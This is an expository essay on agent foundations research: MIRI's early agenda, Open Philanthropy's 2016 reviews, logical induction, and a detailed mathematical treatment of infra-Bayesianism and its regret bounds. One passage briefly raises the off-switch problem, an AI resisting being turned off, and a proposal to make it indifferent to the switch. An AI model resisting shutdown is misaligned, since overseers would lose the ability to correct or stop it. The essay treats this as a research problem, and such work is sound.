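# Infra-Bayesianism, finite factored sets and selection theorems: did they make agent foundations precise, and what has been proved?

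## What was the criticism, and what would answer it?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research in which people try to describe mathematically what it means for an ideal or very capable agent to hold beliefs, weigh options and pursue a goal. They hope that a good description would help engineers build advanced AI whose aims match those of its makers. The field took its name and most of its early problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that moved to full-time technical research in 2013. MIRI dates its agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, to 2014.

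Critics have long said that the problems in agent foundations are too vague for anyone to tell whether the field is making progress. In 2020 and 2021, researchers began three new agendas (infra-Bayesianism, finite factored sets and selection theorems) to state exact problems and prove things about them. Whether this work met the criticism depends on which criticism is meant, because the critics' texts contain more than one.

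### Two of the original questions

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* puts the largest share of its tractable questions under highly reliable agent designs, which are architectures that dependably pursue a set of objectives even in situations the programmers never foresaw. The agenda calls for theory because programmers can't test for situations they haven't imagined.

One question was how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. The best-known formal model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, avoids this question. AIXI considers every computable rule by which the world might respond to its actions, gives simpler rules more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so none of the computable worlds it considers contains AIXI. The agent sits outside the world and exchanges messages with it, whereas a real program runs on a chip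 inside the world, where people can copy it, predict it or switch it off. In January 2015, MIRI released *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*, a report by Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director at the time of the disputes described below.

Another question was what counts as a correct counterfactual. To choose between actions, an agent has to compare what would happen if it took each of them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, gives the example of two copies of one AI in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It seems right for each copy to think "if I cooperate, so does the other". But a deterministic program has only one possible output. If it will in fact defect, then "this program outputs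 *cooperate*" is logically false, like a wrong sum. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so logic doesn't tell the agent which consequences to draw from cooperating. Soares describes the whole task of an AI as finding the action that makes a certain function large, namely the goodness of the world if the AI takes that action. Decision theory has to specify what "if" should mean in that description.

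Here, a problem is well-posed if it is stated exactly enough that people who disagree about its importance would still agree on whether a proposed solution solves it. Neither question meets this standard. If someone proposed a theory of counterfactuals, two careful readers could disagree about whether it was the right one and have no way to settle the disagreement.

### What the critics wrote

The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. MIRI put forward five recent papers or results for review. The reviewers were four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

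Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. That condition matters more now that companies build their strongest systems with deep learning. The advisers compared the output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended $500,000 instead, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date.

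Vagueness plays only a small part in that verdict, and only indirectly, in that Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate". It said that a renewal after two years would probably need either a stronger case that was also easier to evaluate or good results of some other kind. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed sooner than that, with $3.75 million over three years, while recalling that it had been unconvinced by the approach and had struggled to judge the technical quality of the research.

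*Inductive Coherence*, one of the papers reviewed, dealt with probabilities for mathematical statements. Most people would put about 1/10 on the claim that the 10^100-th decimal digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory permits only 0 or 1, because the digit has a definite value even if nobody has computed it. The paper defined a property called uniform coherence for programs that estimate such probabilities, and proved that some program has it. An external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) found the paper clear and the theorems apparently correct, but asked why anyone should want the property. Part of it constrains the estimates for sequences of statements in which each implies the next. The reviewer asked, "Why do we care about such sequences?" and saw no reason why a real decision-maker's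 estimates should obey that constraint. The paper also gave no way to know how close an early estimate was to the value the program would eventually settle on.

Now, "find a program with uniform coherence" was a well-posed problem. A reader who thought it unimportant could still see that the paper had solved it. The imprecision lay one step earlier, in the passage from "how should a reasoner with limited time assign probabilities to mathematics?" to that particular property. I take this to be the strong version of the well-posedness criticism

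The criticism applies even when every theorem is sound. If nothing settles whether a formal problem fairly represents the informal one, a group can keep proving theorems while outsiders cannot tell whether it is getting closer to solving the informal problem.

Critics of agent foundations have tended to conflate this complaint with two others, that the work is irrelevant and that it is slow. An adviser who reviewed MIRI's work on formal logic found it technically impressive, but expected real AI systems to reason by heuristics and so doubted that the obstacle it addressed would ever arise. Answering that objection would take an argument or a working application that connects the theorem to systems people build, and making the problem more exact would not help. The charge of slowness appears in a review of a paper on delayed predictions, whose reviewer thought that any competent graduate student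 could derive the main results in a day or two. More results, or harder ones, would answer that charge but not the charge of irrelevance.

The dispute over "realism about rationality" bears on both the charge of vagueness and the charge of irrelevance. Richard Ngo introduced the phrase in September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, for a mindset in which intelligence resembles momentum more than it resembles evolutionary fitness. Physicists define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but none of them can write down a simple equation that yields an animal's fitness from its basic traits. If intelligence is like fitness, the subject itself is vague, and any exact problem will leave out most of what made the question interesting. A decent answer is that biologists still have a mathematical theory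 of natural selection, which explains a good deal without computing the fitness of any particular animal. It is less clear whether a theory of agents that general would help anyone make a particular AI safe. According to the wiki page, the participants also disagree about what their disagreement is.

### The defence, and logical induction

MIRI's researchers did not deny that their questions lacked a settled form. They replied that finding one was the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher there, wrote before the reviews came in that the main benefit was "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". His example, which Soares reprinted, was the off switch. People joke that an AI might resist being turned off, but Stuart Armstrong made a technical proposal to address this, called utility indifference, which aims to give an AI no preference about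 whether anyone presses the switch. The proposal failed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a large step because anyone who has seen it fail knows there is a problem to solve.

That is a reasonable account of how young sciences progress, but accepting it takes a lot of trust. Soares admitted that MIRI chose which problems to pursue using "inchoate mathematical intuitions" that it found very hard to pass on, and he hoped that a track record would eventually make them easier to judge. His best candidate for such a record was logical induction.

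In the spring of 2016 MIRI had two partial methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Inductive coherence, earlier called uniform coherence, respected logical relations, so the probabilities of two claims that exclude each other add up to at most 1 even while nobody knows which is true. The method in the paper on delayed predictions picked up statistical patterns. A reasoner using it who has seen enough digits of π comes to consider a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither paper was compelling alone, but he found it interesting that the simple ways of achieving the two aims did not fit together. Attempts to reconcile them led to a new definition, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published later that year in *Logical Induction*.

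The definition treats probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner posts prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences, and a share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true. A separate process releases newly proved theorems over time. Traders, which are programs with a limited running time, buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed bound while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Versions of both earlier aims follow from the definition, because some trader could exploit a reasoner that ignored either kind of pattern for ever.

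Nobody could have asked in 2014 whether a logical inductor exists, because the term had not yet been defined. The definition and the proof that one exists came at almost the same time, as the defenders' account of their work would predict. But this is a single example, and the people who met the standard had chosen it themselves.

### Four tests

Each of the later agendas faces the same four tests:

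1. Is there an exact statement, one that even a hostile reader could use to reject a wrong answer?
2. Has anyone proved it?
3. Has anyone outside the group that posed it checked the proof or used the result?
4. Does the statement capture the informal question that prompted it?

Pure mathematics doesn't have to pass the fourth test. *Agent foundations*, an essay from 2025, points out that mathematicians do not require their axioms or theorems to reflect anything in reality, whereas a scientific theory has to match what people observe. The essay's subtitle describes the field as neither pure mathematics nor science. That makes the fourth test the hardest to apply, since neither a proof nor an experiment settles it.

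Logical induction passes the tests of exactness and proof. The 2016 review provides little evidence on outside scrutiny. Open Philanthropy obtained no external review, because MIRI had not yet written up the result and wanted it kept confidential, and only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from a presentation. Logical induction partly passes the fourth test. Its definition captures something substantial about reasoning with limited computing power, but it constrains only the long run. A reasoner would still qualify if its prices on the first million days were replaced with nonsense, provided that the later prices stayed the same. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had already objected to inductive coherence on this ground, arguing that an engineer can learn little about a system that thinks for a while and then acts from a guarantee about what it eventually concludes.

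### Environment, policy, regret and hypothesis class

Much of the mathematics below depends on four terms, which can be explained using a machine with two buttons. Each press pays either 1 coin or nothing.

An *environment* is a rule giving the probability of each next observation, given everything observed and done so far. Here the observation is the payment. In environment L, the left button always pays and the right never does; in environment R, the reverse is true. A *hypothesis class* is the set of descriptions of the world that a learner is built to consider, in this case L and R. A *policy* is a rule giving the agent's next action, given the same history. One policy is to press left first, then stay with left if it pays and otherwise switch to right permanently.

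*Regret* is how much worse a policy does than a stated benchmark. Here the benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows the environment, which earns 10 coins over ten presses in either L or R. The policy above earns 10 in L and 9 in R, so its regret is 0 in L and 1 in R. Over *n* presses, its average regret per press is at most 1/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Always pressing left has an average regret of 1 per press in R, however long it plays.

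Suppose, though, that the machine follows a rule outside the class, under which the first press pays nothing and each later press pays one coin only if it differs from the one before. The learner presses left and gets nothing, switches to right and gets a coin, then keeps pressing right. After ten presses it has 1 coin. Someone who knew the rule would alternate and earn 9, so the learner's regret is 8. Compared with the better of the two policies that always press the same button, its regret is −1, because both of those policies earn nothing. The same behaviour has positive regret against one benchmark and negative regret against the other, so a claim about regret means little without a stated benchmark.

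The choice shaped the paper on delayed predictions too. Its learner tries to do as well as the best of a class of predictors, but learns the outcomes late. If the delay grows exponentially, the learner has seen only about log *T* outcomes by step *T*. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy observed that it then cannot work out which predictor to follow. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor therefore changed the benchmark. They proved that if the class contains a predictor that makes the best possible use of the observations so far, their algorithm's predictions approach that predictor's.

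### The three agendas

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to address problems like the alternating machine, where the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true environment (such problems are called *nonrealizable*). Each hypothesis only partly specifies the environment, and the agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result across all the environments the hypothesis allows.

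In 2021, Garrabrant proposed finite factored sets as a way to reason about time and dependence without choosing a list of variables in advance. They represent a finite set of possible worlds as a product of independent factors, and Garrabrant defines when one variable comes before another by comparing the factors that determine each.

John Wentworth coined the term "selection theorems" in 2021. These are results about the structure or behaviour that agents will have if a process such as evolution or machine-learning training selects them for doing well across a class of environments.

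## What problem does infra-Bayesianism state?

The learner that lost to the alternating machine had two rules in its hypothesis class, and adding the right third rule would have solved its problem. This remedy isn't available to an agent in the real world, because its hypothesis class can't contain the true environment. Kosoy gave two reasons for this in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The first is that a learner has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the learner itself, whereas the real world contains the learner and much else. The second is a paradox of self-reference, in which an agent that had an exact forecast of its own next action could read the forecast and do the opposite.

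If Kosoy is right, real agents always face nonrealizable problems, in which none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. But nearly all the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards, assumes that one hypothesis is exactly true.

Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls the obstacle irreflexivity, meaning that an agent can't specify a hypothesis that is more complex to compute than the agent itself. A reader of Gelb's essay raised a fair doubt about how much this matters. Suppose a learner can submit any network to a hidden function, which returns either the size of the largest group of points all joined to one another or the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Both are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner can't hope to simulate either function. It can still tell them apart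 by submitting a network of 20 points, every one joined to every other, because the first function returns 20 and the second returns 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a hypothesis class that was feasible to learn and also contained an exact description of the universe. That seems right enough to settle the practical question, though it is a judgement about plausible hypothesis classes and not a theorem.

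### Two players who cannot model each other

Other agents cause the same problem. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. The prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. If it does, a classical theorem on the merging of opinions guarantees that the agent's predictions will come to match what happens, as long as the agent keeps to the same policy. The theorem doesn't apply to a prior without a grain of truth.

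Suppose two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, and each can consider any opponent that needs at most a thousand steps of computation to pick a move. To choose its own move, each player has to work out what all of those opponents would do, which generally takes far more than a thousand steps. So neither player is among the opponents that the other considers, and neither prior has a grain of truth. Raising the limit doesn't help, because it also makes both players harder to model.

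The difficulty can be one-sided if one player is much stronger than the other. Gelb imagines an agent called Omega that has a perfect model of another agent, Bob. Bob then can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of Bob himself. MIRI researchers found a way for equally strong agents to include each other in their hypothesis classes, using a device called a reflective oracle. Kosoy considers it fragile because the players must agree in advance on the oracle and on the type of prior.

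The harm done by a missing grain of truth depends on the environment. Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin has some fixed but unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the forecaster gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next flip. If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which is wrong but tolerable. Gelb gives a worse case, a coin that lands 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. The forecast for heads never settles, and it climbs to about 2/3 by the end of each long run of heads, just before an even longer run of tails.

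### A policy with tiny regret that fails badly

A policy that does well on every hypothesis in its class can still fail to behave sensibly outside it. David Matolcsi (2023) gives a simple example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

The agent has two actions. The good action has a loss of 0 and the bad action has a loss of 1, and the agent knows this from the start. After each action it observes a 0 or a 1, which doesn't affect its loss. Its hypothesis class consists of bandits, which are environments where the probability of each observation depends only on the action just taken. One possible policy is to play the bad action as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then switch permanently to the good action when the pattern first breaks.

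If each observation is a fair coin flip, each further observation continues the pattern with probability 1/2. The expected number of bad moves is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and it is at most 2.2 for any other bandit. Over a thousand moves, the policy's average regret against the best policy for someone who knows the environment is at most 0.0022 under every hypothesis in the class. But in an environment that produces 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, the agent plays the bad action every time, and its average regret is 1, the worst possible.

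A little random noise in the environment wouldn't prevent the failure, because a looser version of the policy can allow occasional breaks in the pattern and still have tiny regret on every bandit. With a wider hypothesis class, the agent still fails, but on a more complicated sequence.

Matolcsi concedes that the example feels contrived, since it is hard to see why anyone would end up with such a policy. A Bayesian agent that minimised its average regret exactly would avoid the policy if it knew that its actions didn't affect the observations and gave every finite sequence of observations a nonzero probability. But finding the exact minimum usually takes far too much computation, and learning theorists prefer guarantees that cover every policy with low regret. The example shows that low regret inside the class isn't enough for such a guarantee.

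### From incomplete models to infra-Bayesianism

People manage with much less than a full model of the world. Someone who has learned that hot stoves burn stops touching them, whatever else remains uncertain. Kosoy had already built partial hypotheses of this kind for forecasting in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). The paper considers a sequence of bits arranged in pairs, where the second bit of each pair copies the first and the first bits may follow any rule. An *incomplete model* of this sequence specifies only the copying rule. Formally, it is the convex set of all probability distributions that obey the rule.

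Kosoy proved that for any countable collection of incomplete models there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model in the collection that the true process satisfies. The proof adapts the method of logical induction, using traders whose bets are sure to be profitable if a given model holds.

A forecaster only observes, but a theory of agents has to describe something that acts. Kosoy's 2018 *Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* aimed at theorems about how an AI will behave over time in an environment it doesn't know, and Gelb describes infra-Bayesianism as a development of that agenda. In 2020 Appel set out to collect Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models into one short write-up. The mathematics turned out not to work, and Kosoy then found a more general object that did. After five months the two published *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism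 Sequence*, the first of several long posts, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa.

Sets of probabilities were already studied under the name of imprecise probability. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) cites Isaac Levi's work from 1980 and later work by Peter Walley for the concept of a credal set. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which a person in effect chooses the option with the best worst case over such a set. Kosoy told AXRP about having only a vague idea of this field when the work began. Kosoy describes the main novelty as connecting imprecise probability with reinforcement learning. Kosoy and Appel also had to generalise the sets themselves, for reasons related to updating.

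### Laws, Murphy and learnability

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a credal set is an interval, such as "the chance of payment is between 0.4 and 0.9, inclusive". The agent has no view about which chances inside the interval are more likely. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

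An ordinary hypothesis, combined with a policy, gives one probability distribution over everything the agent might do and see. Infra-Bayesianism instead uses a *law* Λ, which maps each policy π to a credal set Λ(π) of such distributions. For example, "every other bit is 0" is a law, and so is "the left button pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9".

To choose between policies the agent needs a single number for each. Let *U* be the total reward, and write *P*(*U*) for its expected value under a distribution *P*. The value of a policy under a law is

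*V*(π, Λ) = the minimum of *P*(*U*) over all *P* in Λ(π).

The *maximin* rule picks the policy with the highest *V*, meaning the best guaranteed result. Kosoy and Appel imagine an adversary, *Murphy*, who chooses the worst distribution that the law allows. Murphy only represents the minimum in the formula, but the picture is useful because he knows the agent's whole policy in advance. Matolcsi points out that Murphy can treat the agent well for a while if this teaches it a lesson that does it more harm later.

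Gelb illustrates the rule's benefit with a bet against a better predictor. There are two independent yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 chance that the answer is yes. Omega, the predictor, asks one of them, and the player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who doesn't think his bet can influence the answer, expects a small profit and accepts. But Omega is good at predicting both the answers and Bob's bets, and asks him a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses about 47 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that contains a distribution for every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. For any bet she could make, she expects to lose under at least one distribution in the set. Refusing guarantees her $0,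 so she refuses.

*Regret against a law* compares a policy with the best guarantee that any policy could have achieved under the same law:

*R*(π, Λ) = the maximum of *V*(π′, Λ) over all policies π′, minus *V*(π, Λ).

If every credal set contains a single distribution, the law is an ordinary environment and *R* is the ordinary regret relative to an agent that knows that environment.

The last definition concerns learning. Let *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the rewards at successive steps, and let γ be a number below 1 that says how patient the agent is:

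*U* = (1 − γ)(*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count for more, and rewards lost during a fixed period of exploration barely lower the average. A class of laws is *learnable* if one family of policies, with a policy for each γ, has regret *R* that goes to 0 as γ approaches 1 under every law in the class. The same family has to work for all of the laws because the agent doesn't know at the start which of them hold.

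Some classes fail this test. Suppose that in one environment the left door leads to the best possible reward for ever and the right door to the worst, and that in another the doors are swapped. No policy has low regret in both, because the first move can't be undone. Neither infra-Bayesianism nor classical learning theory is meant to solve the problem of such traps.

With these definitions, Kosoy and Appel can ask which classes of laws are learnable and how fast regret can fall. The problem is well posed, because even someone who thinks worst-case reasoning is foolish could check a proof that a class is learnable, or produce a counterexample. A proof of learnability also applies to nonrealizable environments, since no hypothesis in the class has to describe the environment completely. If the true environment obeys one of the laws in a learnable class, a patient agent can expect at least the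 best reward that any policy could guarantee under that law, less an amount that shrinks to zero as its patience grows.

### What zero regret can hide

Much depends on the benchmark. Suppose option A pays one coin per round with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and option B pays one coin per round with a probability of exactly 0.5. Under this law, A guarantees an average of 0.4 coins per round and B guarantees 0.5, so the maximin rule picks B.

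Suppose that A's true chance of paying is 0.9. An agent that always picks B earns 0.5 a round, so its regret relative to an agent that knows the true chance is 0.4 a round. Its regret against the law is zero, because no policy could have guaranteed more than 0.5 under that law. An agent that always picks A would earn 0.9 a round, but its regret against the law would be 0.1, because the law allows A's chance to be as low as 0.4 and this definition of regret doesn't depend on the true chance.

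A run of good results from A wouldn't change the verdict either, as long as this law is the only hypothesis. Under the law, the chance can vary within the interval from round to round, so Murphy could make A's results good for a hundred rounds and bad afterwards.

### Updating without contradicting earlier plans

An agent that fixed its entire policy at the outset would not need to update its beliefs, but practical agents reconsider as evidence comes in. The obvious way to update a plain credal set, applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in it, can make an agent that follows the maximin rule abandon a plan it was right to adopt.

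Kosoy and Appel illustrate the problem with two games. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 if it says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has no idea which game it is playing. Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the two plans left to compare are saying what the coin shows and always saying "tails".

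| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The better plan is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2 in both games, updating each game separately leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Saying "heads" would then earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0 either way. The agent is now indifferent between keeping to its plan and breaking it, although breaking it halves the guarantee it started with.

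What the agent has lost is the reward it would have earned had the coin landed tails. That reward was 0.5 of the expected total in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so REVERSE HEADS was the game that needed protecting. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution with a pair (*m*, *b*). The *measure* *m* is like a probability distribution except that it needn't add up to 1, and it records how likely the agent's present situation was from the start. The *offset* *b* is the expected reward from the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. A set *B* of such pairs gives a reward function *f* the value

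*B*(*f*) = the minimum of *m*(*f*) + *b* over all pairs (*m*, *b*) in *B*,

where *m*(*f*) is the sum of the rewards weighted by *m*. With the offsets included, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, exactly as in the original plan, and the agent says "tails".

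The general rule also rescales the result. Let *L* be the event that the agent has observed, let *g* be the reward it would have received if *L* hadn't happened, and write ⟨*f*, *g*⟩ for the function that equals *f* where *L* happens and *g* where it doesn't. The update replaces each pair (*m*, *b*) with a new pair:

new measure = (*m* restricted to *L*) / *Z*

new offset = (*b* + *m*⟨0, *g*⟩ − *B*⟨0, *g*⟩) / *Z*

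where *Z* = *B*⟨1, *g*⟩ − *B*⟨0, *g*⟩.

The term *m*⟨0, *g*⟩ adds the reward from the excluded branch to the offset. Subtracting *B*⟨0, *g*⟩ removes the part common to every pair, and *Z* takes the place of the probability of *L* in Bayes' rule. In the example, *B*⟨0, *g*⟩ is 0.25 and *Z* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Both measures scale up to ordinary probability distributions, with an offset of 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" then has a worst case of 0.5, and saying "heads" has a worst case of 0. When *B* is initially a single distribution with no offset, the terms in *g* cancel and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

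Sets of pairs that meet some further technical conditions are called *infradistributions*, and credal sets are the simplest kind. The drawback of this repair is that the agent can't update its beliefs without knowing its reward function and what it would have done in the branch that didn't occur, neither of which Bayes' rule requires.

One commenter on the sequence asked why an agent that has seen the coin should defer to its earlier self, which hadn't. Kosoy answered that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to an earlier prior. Also, regret is defined from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed for low regret ought to stay consistent with it. This is a good reason for anyone who accepts low regret as the goal, but it probably won't persuade someone who thinks the agent should do what looks best now.

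### Is the rule too pessimistic?

Another commenter objected to planning for the worst case at all, because the worst case for a person is having a stroke within the next few seconds, and nobody chooses a policy by how well it would do then. The agent that turns down an option worth 0.9 seems to confirm the objection.

Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian agents don't plan for the worst case overall, because they still have a prior over many laws. The agent takes the minimum only inside each law and then averages across laws in the ordinary Bayesian way. If ζ(Λ) is the prior probability of law Λ, it picks the policy that maximises

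the sum of ζ(Λ) × *V*(π, Λ) over all laws Λ.

One of those laws can set a low upper bound on the chance of a stroke, and an agent that learns this law will plan accordingly.

The reply works in the example with two options. We can add a narrower law, under which A's chance of paying is between 0.8 and 0.9 and B's is still 0.5. If the agent gives each law a probability of 1/2, a single round of A is worth (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6, which is more than B's 0.5. A is worth more than B whenever the narrower law has a probability above 1/4. Over many rounds, an agent that learns both laws has to try A occasionally, because always choosing B would give it a regret of 0.3 per round under the narrower law.

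If a law allows Murphy to ruin the agent no matter what the agent does, that law adds the same amount to every policy's score and doesn't influence the choice. A law that makes disaster likely but leaves a few actions worthwhile, such as saying goodbye to one's family, has some influence, depending on its prior probability and how much those actions matter under it.

It is somewhat odd to assign probabilities to laws after refusing to assign them to environments. Kosoy argues that the true environment is surely missing from the hypothesis class, but that the class probably contains some useful law the environment obeys. The prior then serves mainly to require lower regret on simple laws than on complicated ones. Kosoy justifies taking the minimum inside each law, rather than, say, the maximum, by the guarantee it gives when the law is true. An agent that assumed the best case would have no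 assurance of getting it.

These replies answer the charge that an infra-Bayesian agent must expect disaster everywhere. They also mean its caution is only as reasonable as the laws in its prior. If its prior contains only the law with the wide interval, it will always choose B, even if A pays nine times out of ten, and its regret against that law will be zero.

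## What has been proved about infra-Bayesian learning?

A class of laws is learnable if a patient agent's regret eventually becomes negligible under every law in the class. This definition doesn't specify how quickly that happens, but researchers have since proved how fast regret can fall for many classes. For one class, they have found a learner that achieves nearly the best possible rate with manageable computation.

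Most of the theorems use undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of rounds, *T*. Total regret is *T* times the highest reward per round that any policy could guarantee under the law, minus the total reward the agent expects when Murphy minimizes it. If total regret grows in proportion to √*T*, average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. Over a million rounds, the average is then about 0.001 times a constant that depends on the problem.

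### Learnability without a rate

The simplest classes consist of bandits, which have no memory. According to a classical theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, every class of bandits is learnable. If the class is finite, the agent can play the action that has done best on average and try the others less and less often. If it is countably infinite, the agent can consider more of the hypotheses as its patience grows.

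In an infra-bandit, each action has a credal set instead of a single distribution. Past average rewards are therefore a poor guide to future rewards, because Murphy can pick a different distribution in every round. An agent with finitely many actions can use Exp3, an algorithm designed for opponents who change the rewards however they like. Exp3 picks actions at random and gradually favours those that have given high rewards. With *K* actions over *T* rounds, its expected total reward is at most about √(*KT*) below what any single action would have earned. The action with the best guarantee under the true law would have earned at least that guarantee on average, whatever Murphy did. So Exp3's regret against the law is also at most about √(*KT*), and the agent doesn't need to know which laws are in the class.

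In other environments, an action can affect what happens much later. Another classical theorem is that a class of these environments is learnable if each has finitely many states, possibly hidden, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

Similar reasoning applies to laws. Suppose that the agent can see the current state, that each law gives a credal set of next states for every action, and that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does. If there are finitely many such laws, the agent can calculate the average reward that each one guarantees and follow the best policy for the law with the highest guarantee. If its reward over a long stretch falls short of that guarantee by more than chance would explain, it rejects the law and moves to the next. The true law is almost certainly never rejected, so the current law's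 guarantee is always at least as high as the true law's, and each rejected law accounts for only one stretch of such low reward.

This agent may never find out which law is true, because it can follow a false law forever as long as its rewards at least match what that law guarantees. The argument also gives little indication of how long the agent needs. Matolcsi judged in 2023 that the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak".

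### Infinitely many options

The bound for Exp3 is useless if the number of options is infinite. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives the example of a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights. The average number of leisure trips by residents of one neighbourhood is stable, but the split between the beach and the cinema is hard to predict and may jump when a red light becomes slightly longer. A law can fix the average total and leave the split to Murphy. Kosoy called such problems imprecise bandits, and later papers call them *robust bandits*.

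In a smaller example, the agent picks a number *x* between −1 and 1, then observes a point in a disc of radius 1. Its reward is the point's height above the centre. Under the law, the point's average horizontal position is θ + 0.3*x*, where θ is an unknown number between −0.5 and 0.5. The law doesn't specify the height, so Murphy picks the lowest point in the disc at that position. If θ is 0.3, then *x* = 1 puts the point at 0.6 and guarantees a reward of −0.8, while *x* = −1 puts it at 0 and guarantees only −1. If θ is −0.3, the two guarantees swap. The agent therefore has to learn the sign of θ, but it doesn't have to predict heights.

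Kosoy's theorem covers problems in which each law constrains only the average outcome, through linear equations. A finite list of parameters identifies the law, and the equations are also linear in those parameters. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too steeply.

The algorithm, called IUCB, keeps a *confidence set* of the laws that fit the outcomes so far. It works in cycles:

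1. Find the law in the confidence set with the highest guarantee, and the option that achieves it.
2. Play that option until the average outcome would rule out a substantial part of the set.
3. Remove the laws that don't fit the average, and start again.

The algorithm chooses the law in its confidence set that guarantees the most reward, assuming Murphy does the worst that law allows. The true law is almost certainly in the confidence set, so the chosen law guarantees at least as much as the true one. If rewards match the chosen law's guarantee, the agent has no regret. If they fall short, the average outcome must break the chosen law's equations, which gives the agent evidence against that law. Kosoy proved that this can happen only a limited number of times before the confidence set becomes too thin for the remaining uncertainty to matter much.

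Ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with *T*, the resulting regret is at most about

*R* × *Z*² × *W*^(5/6) × √*T* / *S*.

*Z* is the dimension of the parameter space and *W* is the number of independent equations. *R* is a kind of condition number, which measures how unevenly the equations magnify errors across options and laws. *S* is the sine of the angle at which the set of points satisfying the equations meets the edge of the set of possible outcomes.

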